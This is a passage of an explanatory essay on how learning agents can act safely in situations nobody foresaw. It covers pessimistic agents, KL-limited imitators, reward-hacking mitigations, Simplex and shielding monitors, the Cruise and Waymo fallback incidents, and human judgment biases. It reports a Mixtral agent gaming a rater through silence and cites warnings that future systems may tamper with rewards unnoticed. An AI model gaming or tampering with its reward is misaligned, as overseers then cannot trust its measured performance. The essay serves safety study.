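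1. The agent takes the most probable world-models, in order, until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95 percent. (This β has nothing to do with the designer's skill.)
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve.
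4. It defers to the mentor if that estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it acts.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models, and that actual rewards always lie between some small positive number and 1. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls toward zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. This holds even if nobody could describe the event or recognize it at the time, provided it isn't too complex for the agent's models to detect.

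For any unprecedented event *E*, the proof relies on a world-model that matches the true world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent can't rule this model out by observation, because *E* has never happened. As long as the agent takes this model into account, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or defers if every option is that bad.

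If the agent's initial belief in the gloomy model is *w* and its level of pessimism is β, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/*w*. With *w* = 0.001 and β = 0.95, this bound is 50, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 percent requires β = 0.99999. Events that take longer to describe generally have a smaller *w*, so they require still more pessimism.

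This agent suits the hospital better than one that only avoids whatever is new. If driving past the patient, waiting and turning back are all unprecedented, each may have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent leaves the decision to a person. The robot still has to recognize that the patient is not just an obstacle, and the mentor has to be available. But the mentor doesn't have to foresee the problem. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human supervisor who steps in when needed might not spot a dangerous sequence of actions, even one they would never carry out themselves.

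A pessimistic agent can still do more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin, earning 1 point for heads and half a point for tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

Nobody can run this agent except with a very simple set of models. Cohen and Hutter also give no bound on how long the agent takes to perform as well as its mentor. Almost every night in a hospital is new in some way, so a very pessimistic robot could spend a long time asking about trolleys.

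### Imitators in new situations

Quantilizers need a trusted base policy, and for most tasks nobody has written one down. The usual substitute is a model trained to predict what people do. Developers have often used this substitute with language models, training them first to imitate human text and then to earn rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from the original imitation model.

The usual measure of how far the agent's policy π strays from the base policy D is the *KL divergence*, Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/D(a)), expressed in *nats*. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 strays by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and a limit of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000.

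Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a limit may not prevent novel bad behavior, even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. Their reasoning applies to a predictor that has recorded porters for 10,000 nights without a single patient lying on the floor. The record perfectly fits two hypotheses. The first is that porters always behave considerately, and the second is that they do so until someone is lying in the corridor and then go as fast as they can. A predictor that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its data must give the second some probability.

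The predictor gives more credence to simpler hypotheses. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits of code to describe than the first, the predictor gives it roughly a millionth of the weight. An agent optimizing for speed can wait for the unusual event and then act on the second hypothesis, for a penalty of about 14 nats. More nights of data don't raise the penalty as long as the event remains new. They only leave fewer simple events that are still new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

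In the 2020 proof, a hypothesis that no data could exclude made the agent careful because the agent planned for the worst, but here the same sort of hypothesis lets the agent misbehave, because the imitator counts misbehavior as something a person might do.

The theory concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of the model played the student. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. Some runs limited the agent's total KL divergence from the unmodified model to 10 nats, and others limited it to 20.

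The agent learned to write nothing, because the student then tends to write nothing back, and the rater scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns half a point. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, and staying silent added little. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also stopped leaving blank lines, which made room for more empty replies. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unmodified teacher over the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

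Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who answers "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator copied. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a limit that looks strict per word may be loose for a whole conversation.

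The experiment shows an agent finding a simple, inhuman policy that an imitator hadn't ruled out, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory, as Cohen and colleagues say. Mixtral is also an old model by now, and a silent teacher is not a disaster.

Their proposed repair is to make the imitator itself pessimistic. It considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Whatever probability is left over goes to asking for help. With three invented models of a porter who finds a patient, the calculation looks like this:

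| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the ward desk and wait | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Turn back | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Drive past | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.30 |

In Model C, porters never drive past, so an agent with any finite KL limit from the pessimistic imitator never does either. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, staying close to the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

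Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns approximates one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### What caution costs

Asking for help takes up someone's time, and the pessimistic imitator may ask often. The sum over all time of the cube of its asking probability is guaranteed to be finite, but this still allows many requests. For example, a probability that falls as 1/t^0.4, where *t* is the number of steps so far, meets the condition and adds up to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

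An agent can also be too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which maximizing the worst possible return did more harm than good, which is why their agent ignores the least probable models. Setting β, which controls how pessimistic the agent is, too low removes the protection, while setting it too high produces an agent that hardly acts without its mentor.

Recent work on language models shows a similar tension. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a model on mathematics and found that KL penalties forced a trade-off between stability and improvement. Penalizing the model for departing from its original version made performance deteriorate rapidly. *ARMOR* then penalized departures from the best version found so far, but even that wasn't enough to keep training stable while the model improved. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trained agents to operate apps and websites, got better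 results with a very light penalty, which made training steadier and made scores on recorded tasks a better guide to success on live ones. Neither result shows how the models would behave in a situation their developers never considered, but together they suggest why a developer might keep the penalty light.

A simpler method for language models, called best-of-*N*, is to generate *N* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. This can't make any answer more than *N* times as likely as before, so Taylor's bound applies with *N* in place of 1/q. One participant in a comment exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Best-of-*N* avoids that training, but its base policy is only as trustworthy as the language model that generates the answers.

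*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to this method by subtracting a penalty from each answer's reward. The penalty is larger for answers that are less typical of the model, on the theory that the reward is reliable only for typical answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly has the agent learn less from rewards that are probably wrong.

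*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that the true reward has at least a certain correlation with the written one, so it needs no detailed prior over rewards. It trains the agent against the worst reward consistent with that assumption. Across a wide range of correlations, this gave higher and steadier true reward than an earlier method. Somebody still has to choose the correlation, and a value measured on ordinary nights at the hospital is weak evidence about a night when a patient is on the floor.

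Penalizing atypical actions could discourage the robot in that corridor from calling the ward desk about a patient. The robot drives around obstacles every night and almost never calls the desk. Unless its base policy already treats a patient differently from a trolley, driving around the patient is typical, and the penalty applies to calling the desk.

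## When should an agent switch to a fallback, and is stopping safe?

Pessimistic decision rules make an agent's caution depend on its own models. Engineers who can't verify a complicated controller often leave it unchanged and add a simple controller, along with a monitor that switches to the simple one when necessary. The simple controller's behavior is called the *fallback policy*.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

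*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but can't prove it for a much faster one. The system runs the fast program first and lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

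Controllers are harder, because there is often no quick way to check whether a steering command is right. Sha's *Simplex architecture* checks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. In the hospital robot it would work like this:

1. The learned policy proposes a command, such as "continue at full speed".
2. The monitor predicts where the robot will be, and how fast it will be going, after carrying out the command.
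3. If the simple controller could still stop the robot safely from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.

The monitor doesn't have to identify the best action, which avoids part of the oracle problem. However, engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults they have allowed for.

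The third step depends on distance. Say the robot travels at 1.5 meters per second, the monitor checks five times a second, and the brakes take half a second to act, then slow the robot by 1 meter per second every second. Once the brakes act, a robot moving at speed *v* with deceleration *a* travels v²/(2a) before stopping. The hospital also wants half a meter of clearance from any person.

| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.75 m/s |
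|---|---|---|
| Travel before the next check | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Travel before the brakes act | 0.75 m | 0.38 m |
| Travel while braking | 1.13 m | 0.28 m |
| Clearance | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Distance needed | 2.68 m | 1.31 m |

When the robot is moving at full speed, the monitor must therefore intervene if the patient is less than about 2.7 meters away. Intervening at half a meter would be too late.

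The calculation relies on the floor being dry. If someone has just mopped it and the brakes work half as well, a monitor that still uses 2.7 meters can let the robot hit the patient at about 0.8 meters per second.

### Shielding a learned policy

*Shielding* applies the same principle to each action of a learned policy. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield in three steps:

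1. The designer writes a *safety specification*, a formal list of things that must never happen, and a rough model of how the environment can respond to the agent.
2. A program treats these as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever.
3. While the agent runs, the shield blocks any action that could take it out of those states.

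The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. Replacement works even with a policy that has finished training, but the shield then has to stay on because the policy may never have learned to avoid the forbidden actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 liter per second. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. Opening it could add 6 liters before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 liters. Closing it could drain 3 liters, so when the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters. Within those limits, the learner can look for the cheapest way to heat the water.

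A shield keeps its own record of the past, so it could enforce some rules that a reward based only on the current state can't. For example, it could enforce "never spend more than ten seconds near a person on the floor without having called the ward desk". It couldn't enforce "call the desk eventually", because no finite record can show that the robot will never call.

If the environment does something the model rules out, such as draining the tank at 5 liters per second through a burst pipe, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield permits every action from then on. Their construction counts the game as won at that point because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. The designer could use the same event to trigger a fallback, but would have to write that fallback separately.

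### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

A monitor that checks distances can only protect against dangers somebody has defined. To catch other dangers, designers add a detector that estimates how much the current situation differs from the training data. It might measure how far the camera image lies from the training images, or how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ for that image. It might also compare the robot's predicted motion with its actual motion. For example, wheels that turn without moving the robot suggest a problem, even if no camera shows the cause.

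All of these measure how unusual a situation is, not how dangerous it is. Christmas decorations in the corridor may set off the detector, while a patient whom the software records as "obstacle, 1.7 meters long" may not. Wray and colleagues use the example of lava and rocks to point out that an agent that can't sense the difference between them can't detect that anything is unusual.

The detector's output is usually a score, and the designer picks the threshold at which the robot stops. Suppose the score rises as the robot gets closer to the patient and sees more detail. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

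| Threshold | Distance from the patient at the alarm | Needless stops per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 m | 80 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 m | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 m | 3 |

A threshold of 0.9 causes few needless stops, but at 1.5 meters per second the alarm comes too late, and the robot hits the patient at nearly 1.2 meters per second. At half the speed, the same alarm would let it stop with just over half a meter to spare. If the hospital accepts slower deliveries, it can therefore have few needless stops and still have the robot stop in time, which is better than any adjustment of the threshold at full speed. The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its backup controller uses the simpler, well-tested control laws of the 747, and Sha writes that the more sophisticated main controller should stay within the conditions the backup can handle.

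Wray and colleagues object that a fixed fallback relies on design assumptions about both what should trigger it and what it should do. Some robots try to work out a new plan and fall back only when a time limit expires. This is close to what Wray and colleagues want, but a preset limit may be far too long in an emergency and needlessly short when nothing is urgent. They propose, but haven't yet built, an agent that quickly rates each situation on general qualities, such as how new and urgent it is and how much control the agent has, and uses the ratings to choose how to make its decision.

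### What counts as a safe stop

The hospital robot can brake and stand still, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can respond to a fault by shutting down, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working. The 777's backup is a second way of flying the plane that must be good enough for the rest of the flight.

Whether a pump can safely stop depends on its job. Sha describes a pump that gives a patient morphine at the press of a button, where the patient is the component nobody can verify. If this pump refuses a dose, the patient is in pain but alive. A pump that supplies a drug to keep up someone's blood pressure can't safely stop.

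Cars are usually in the fail-safe group. Their designers use the term *minimal risk condition*, which the British standards body BSI defines in *Minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. A vehicle should reach it when it can't continue its trip, for instance because a part has failed or it has left the conditions it was designed for. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements and tests for the two simplest maneuvers, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

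Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that a "minimal risk condition" need not minimize risk in any objective sense, and that the engineering document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope. United Nations negotiators used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition" when drafting the rules for driverless vehicles that they adopted in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, the engineering body SAE commented that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report a vehicle that stopped in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop.

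### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

The company commissioned a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator. They and Koopman's analysis give this sequence:

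| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.55 meters short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
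| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car's last chance to prevent the impact by braking came 0.78 seconds before it, just as the pedestrian landed. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman stresses that the car physically had just enough time to avoid her, and that it had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan but hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them.

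The car's next action is more instructive because by then it was carrying out its fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved in a collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. As a precaution for objects the software couldn't identify, its designers had it treat anything other than a vehicle as a person, and this precaution worked.

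The software misjudged the pedestrian's position because she was so close to the car that most of her body was out of view of the laser sensors used to locate the impact. They detected only a raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where its own rules allowed it to stop, but its map also had the edge of that lane in the wrong place. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the system followed its specification using false information.

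A much cruder check limited the damage. The car had a rule to stop when its wheels turned differently, and the pedestrian's body kept one wheel from turning like the others. The rule triggered only after the car had dragged the pedestrian for about four seconds. It had nothing to do with pedestrians, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Koopman thinks a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath. He thinks it should also wait briefly for remote staff to connect, which in this case happened when the car was already moving. He suspects that publicity about stalled robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets had encouraged a design that moved the car so quickly. If he is right, pulling over was meant to fix problems with an earlier fallback, stopping in the road.

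Cruise wrote a software update that would have kept the car where it was. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the time its cars had driven a little over five million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault beforehand. Staying put isn't always right either, for example when a car has stopped on a railroad crossing. A fallback is another specification of acceptable behavior. Its designers face the same unforeseen situations as the designers of the reward, and the machine usually has less time to respond.

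### Stopping in a corridor or halfway through a change

An obvious fallback for the hospital robot is to stop two or three meters from the patient. This prevents a collision and may only delay the robot's task, but in a narrow corridor the robot could block nurses coming to help, or a bed on its way to surgery from another ward. Backing into the nearest doorway would clear the way, provided that nobody is behind the robot or holding on to it.

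Stopping also doesn't help the patient. Emergency services learned of the Cruise collision because a bystander called 911. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted them, although the remote staff could see and hear what had happened. The robot's fallback should therefore include a call for help, and the designers have to specify whom it calls and what it does if nobody answers.

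A software agent can stop at a bad moment. For example, an agent moving a patient's check-up from Thursday to next week might cancel Thursday's appointment first. If a monitor halts it before it books the new one, the patient has no appointment. If it books first and the monitor halts it before it cancels, the patient has two, which is a nuisance but much easier to fix.

Databases have long handled this with *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent stops halfway through one, the database restores the earlier state. But a transaction covers only the database, so it can't undo an email the agent has already sent the patient about the new time.

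The Simplex condition applies here with a small change. Before each step, a monitor can check whether the system would be in an acceptable state if the agent stopped right after it. If not, the agent should either complete the next few steps as a unit or not start them. Otherwise, a monitor that stops the agent as soon as something looks odd could do more harm than whatever looked odd. But letting the agent finish is also risky if the unit itself is the problem, such as a batch that deletes 5,000 records. So the units should be short, and the agent should get confirmation before the first irreversible step.

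### Asking a person

Many systems ask a person when they are unsure, because a person can recognize a situation that no designer listed. The agent needs something safe to do until the answer arrives. A robot can stand still while it waits, but a car at 60 mph covers about 27 meters every second, so asking works for a fast-moving system only if it has another fallback to use in the meantime.

When many agents ask people for help at once, the answers can be delayed, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The power cut disabled traffic signals across the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once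 that a backlog built up, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

For example, suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. On a normal evening, 30 requests a minute cause hardly any delay. If a blackout doubles that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. The average number of requests per car is a poor guide to how many staff are needed, because one unfamiliar event can affect the whole fleet at once.

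The same event can also cut off the people who are supposed to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the streets after an earthquake, flood or fire. Even if stopping is safe for one car, it may not be when many stop at once. Some of Waymo's stopped cars were blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

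Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo was also updating the fleet to cross dark intersections "more decisively". That amounts to raising the threshold for asking a person, which seems reasonable for dark signals because the cars had crossed thousands of them. But it also makes a person less likely to be looking when a car reaches a dark intersection that is unusual in some other way.

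Software agents may also fail to ask when they should. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model to ask first, but the habit carried over poorly to new tools. A check outside the model can hold back every irreversible action until the user approves it, whether or not the model detects that the situation is new. But this interrupts the user more often, and a user who approves 50 harmless requests in a row may not read the next one.

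The hospital might have the robot stop at least half a meter from the patient, call the ward desk, and stay still until a member of staff gives an instruction. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, the robot would call the hospital's emergency number and sound an alarm. This procedure works well for the patient in the corridor. But in a power cut, eight robots might stop in eight dark corridors and call the emergency number within the same minute, even though there is no patient on the floor in any of them.

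## Can people judge behavior in situations nobody has yet met?

If a robot stops to call the ward desk, the patient stays on the floor until it gets an answer. The hospital could collect such answers earlier by showing staff what the robot might do and asking whether they would accept it. Someone would have to create the footage, because none exists of situations that haven't happened.

### Labeling behavior that never happened

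Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, left that job to software. Their method, ReQueST, works in a loop:

1. A neural network trains on recordings of earlier behavior until it can predict what the agent will observe after each action. This *dynamics model* serves as a homemade simulator.
2. The software uses it to generate short imaginary runs.
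3. A person labels each step of those runs with a reward.
4. Several more networks train on the labels to predict the person's rewards. Together they form the *reward model*.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied. Only then does the agent start work, choosing actions by simulating them and comparing their predicted rewards.

In step 2, the software looks for four kinds of run: those on which the reward networks disagree, those with a very high predicted reward (where the prediction may be wrong), those with a very low one (which may be dangerous), and those unlike any it has generated before.

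The original test took place on a flat square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The agent started training at (0, 0), close to the goal, but started the test at (1, 1), close to the trap. An agent that gathers data by moving around in training finds the goal at once and never learns about the trap, whereas ReQueST generated hypothetical positions all over the square. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) reports that the ReQueST agent never crashed in the test, while agents trained by older methods crashed in roughly 70 to 90 percent of runs. The ReQueST agent still reached the goal only about 60 to 80 percent of the time, and the labels came from a program that knew the true rewards, not from a person.

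*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simple 3D arena, where the task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge. They spent another 10 hours giving feedback by watching imaginary clips and drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard agent trained by trial and error ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Counting the contractors' own falls, ReQueST reduced unsafe events by a factor of 3 to 20.

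The work took 170 hours for an arena that contained only apples. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, have too few experts to share the work.

The latest version takes much less of a person's time. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person play a car-racing game inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose. The person then spent 66 minutes comparing 500 pairs of clips from those games. For its best result on the same game, ReQueST needed about 102 minutes of labeling, plus four hours of waiting while the computer generated clips. The new agent also drove better, though it learned almost entirely from one person's answers.

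All three versions can show people only what the simulator can produce. The trap in the first experiment was another pair of coordinates, so the software could reach it by changing two numbers. If no recording from the hospital contains a person lying down, the simulator is unlikely to generate one. Kazantzidis and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Their car still drove well when they changed the color of the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They recommend adding controlled failures to the recordings, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The hospital could likewise film a volunteer lying on the corridor floor, but someone would have to think of that situation first.

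### Strict and lenient judges

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) starts with a driving agent whose simulator contained no ambulances. On a real road, the agent keeps driving confidently when one approaches, because it can't tell that scene from ordinary traffic. The paper represents the judge of the agent's behavior as a function A(s, a), which is 0 if action *a* is acceptable in the real situation *s* and 1 if it isn't.

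In their experiments the function depends on how much worse the action is than the best one available:

A(s, a) = 0 if Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a) < δ, and 1 otherwise.

Q(s, a) is again the highest return available after action *a*, a\* is the best action, and δ is the cutoff. A small δ makes a strict judge and a large δ a lenient one. With invented values that reflect what the hospital really wants, rather than delivery time alone, the robot's night might look like this:

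| Situation | Best action | Robot's action | Gap | δ = 1 | δ = 10 | δ = 50 | δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry bag | Drive round: 40 | Drive round: 40 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Trolley | Pass on the left: 40 | Pass on the right: 37 | 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Visitor on crutches | Wait: 35 | Squeeze past: 15 | 20 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Patient on the floor | Call and wait: 30 | Drive round: −50 | 80 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

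The same robot can fail anywhere from zero to three situations, depending on the judge's cutoff. The strictest judge wrongly objects to which side of a trolley the robot passes, and the most lenient misses the problem involving the patient.

A *blind spot* is a state, as the agent perceives it, that covers at least one real situation where its action is unacceptable. If the robot records both the bag and the patient as "obstacle, 1.7 meters long", that state is a blind spot for any cutoff up to 80, even though the robot handles bags perfectly. One verdict of "unacceptable" is enough to establish a blind spot, but even a thousand verdicts of "acceptable" can't rule one out, since all of them may have been about bags. A majority vote would therefore miss any blind spot where most of the verdicts are "acceptable".

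Ramakrishnan and colleagues got the values by training a second agent in the "real" version of each game, so they already had the right answers. A nurse has no such values to consult. She judges directly, and nobody can see where her cutoff lies, whether it moves during a long shift, or whether a colleague would set it differently.

### A driving test for values

Judging one situation at a time is slow. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest list of questions that would show whether a robot's values match a person's, like a driving test that works for any robot. They count a robot with policy π as aligned to within ε if

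V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state *s*.

V\* is the best return achievable from *s*, measured by the person's reward function, and V^π is the return the robot would get. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

A short test is possible if the robot is *rational*, meaning that it always maximizes some reward function of its own, and if that reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. Each preference the robot expresses then limits what its weights can be.

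Suppose the hospital robot deducts *u* points for each second of delay and *v* points for leaving a patient without help. If it prefers a 20-second call to driving past, then v > 20u. If the hospital wants the robot to help even when this takes 300 seconds, it can ask about 300 seconds straight away instead of working up through 30, 40 and so on. A robot that still prefers to help has v > 300u. If it also prefers a faster delivery when the corridor is empty, then u > 0. Together, these two answers show that the robot prefers to help at any delay up to 300 seconds, so the questions about shorter delays are redundant.

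Brown and colleagues remove redundant questions in the same way. In a small grid with land, water and a goal, two questions were enough to verify any rational robot exactly. In a driving simulation, one test classified every robot correctly using six questions chosen from 100 that a simulated person had answered. In a pilot, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72 percent of the time.

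The assumption about shared features fails for the patient in the corridor, because a robot with no feature for people will treat a question about leaving a patient as one about leaving a bag. Asking what the robot would do, instead of which outcome it prefers, doesn't help either. Exact verification from actions alone is impossible, because a robot that gives the right answer once may act differently the next time it is in the same state. One theorem shows that two questions can verify a robot across infinitely many environments, but the tester must be able to build any test environment and see everything the robot would do in it. The environments must also all have the same set of states, so the theorem covers new arrangements of familiar things.

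### What distorts a verdict

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how accurate people's judgments have to be by corrupting some of the answers they had collected. Their agent got only somewhat worse when they changed 60 percent of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. When they changed answers about pairs in which the car did something unsafe, the agent tolerated up to about 10 percent and broke down beyond 15. Judges therefore have to be right about danger at least six times out of seven, though they can be much less accurate about which of two safe clips is better. Several known biases affect judgments about danger.

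*Outcome bias* is the tendency to think worse of a decision after learning that it turned out badly. Suppose the robot drives round the patient on two nights. On the first, a nurse comes by ten seconds later, and on the second nobody comes until morning. The robot had the same information both times, so the verdict should be the same. Baron and Hershey's classic 1988 experiment found the bias with only 20 participants, each of whom judged decisions with both good and bad endings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again. Each participant in the replication saw only one kind of ending, which makes it a better guide to the hospital, where a judge normally does too.

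Testers can reduce the problem by stopping the clip at the moment of decision, but some dangers only become obvious from what happens next.

People who work with an agent may be even worse judges. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) found in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* that users who got better results rated the agent as more capable, benevolent and honest. All users had the same agent, and the differences in results came from their own behavior.

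People's judgments also depend on what they know about the risks. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 1,638 people. In the first, a car had to brake in its lane or swerve, and either choice might hit someone. When participants knew how likely each choice was to hit someone, their judgments varied considerably with those probabilities. When they didn't know, their judgments varied less, and they tended to regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it didn't have the lowest expected harm. In the second experiment, the car had already hit someone, and knowing this distorted judgments of braking less than judgments of swerving. People's judgments will probably be more consistent when a robot stops than when it tries something cleverer, but they can still be wrong.

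People also show a related tendency, *omission bias*: they judge harm done by acting more harshly than the same harm done by failing to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron demonstrated it in 1991. In a later replication with 313 people, those who read about a harmful act rated the harm as more immoral than those who read about a harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. This bias would lead people to judge the hospital robot less harshly, because it does nothing *to* the patient.

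People may not extend the same leniency to machines. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research in which people blamed AIs more than humans for failing to intervene when doing so could have saved lives. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI system higher than the person using it on causing the harm, deserving blame and being able to foresee the result. But *The AI Double Standard* also describes an experiment in which an AI that put others at risk got less blame than the other parties, so testers can't correct for harshness by a fixed amount. Blame also differs from acceptability, since a nurse might not blame the robot at all and still refuse to have it on her ward.

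Some behavior is too complicated to judge by watching. The panel that Zhang and colleagues asked to spot faulty training software did no better than guessing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Feigh, 2026), people played a game with several AI agents in which the results of a decision came only later. Players often failed to identify the actions that had caused a failure and blamed the wrong agent.

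ReQueST depends on people being able to recognize an unsafe state, or at least one close to unsafe. In a second arena that Rahtz and colleagues built, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward, and the standard agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. Anyone can see an agent touch a red block, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognize, and then no amount of labeling would help.

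### Time, assistance and discussion

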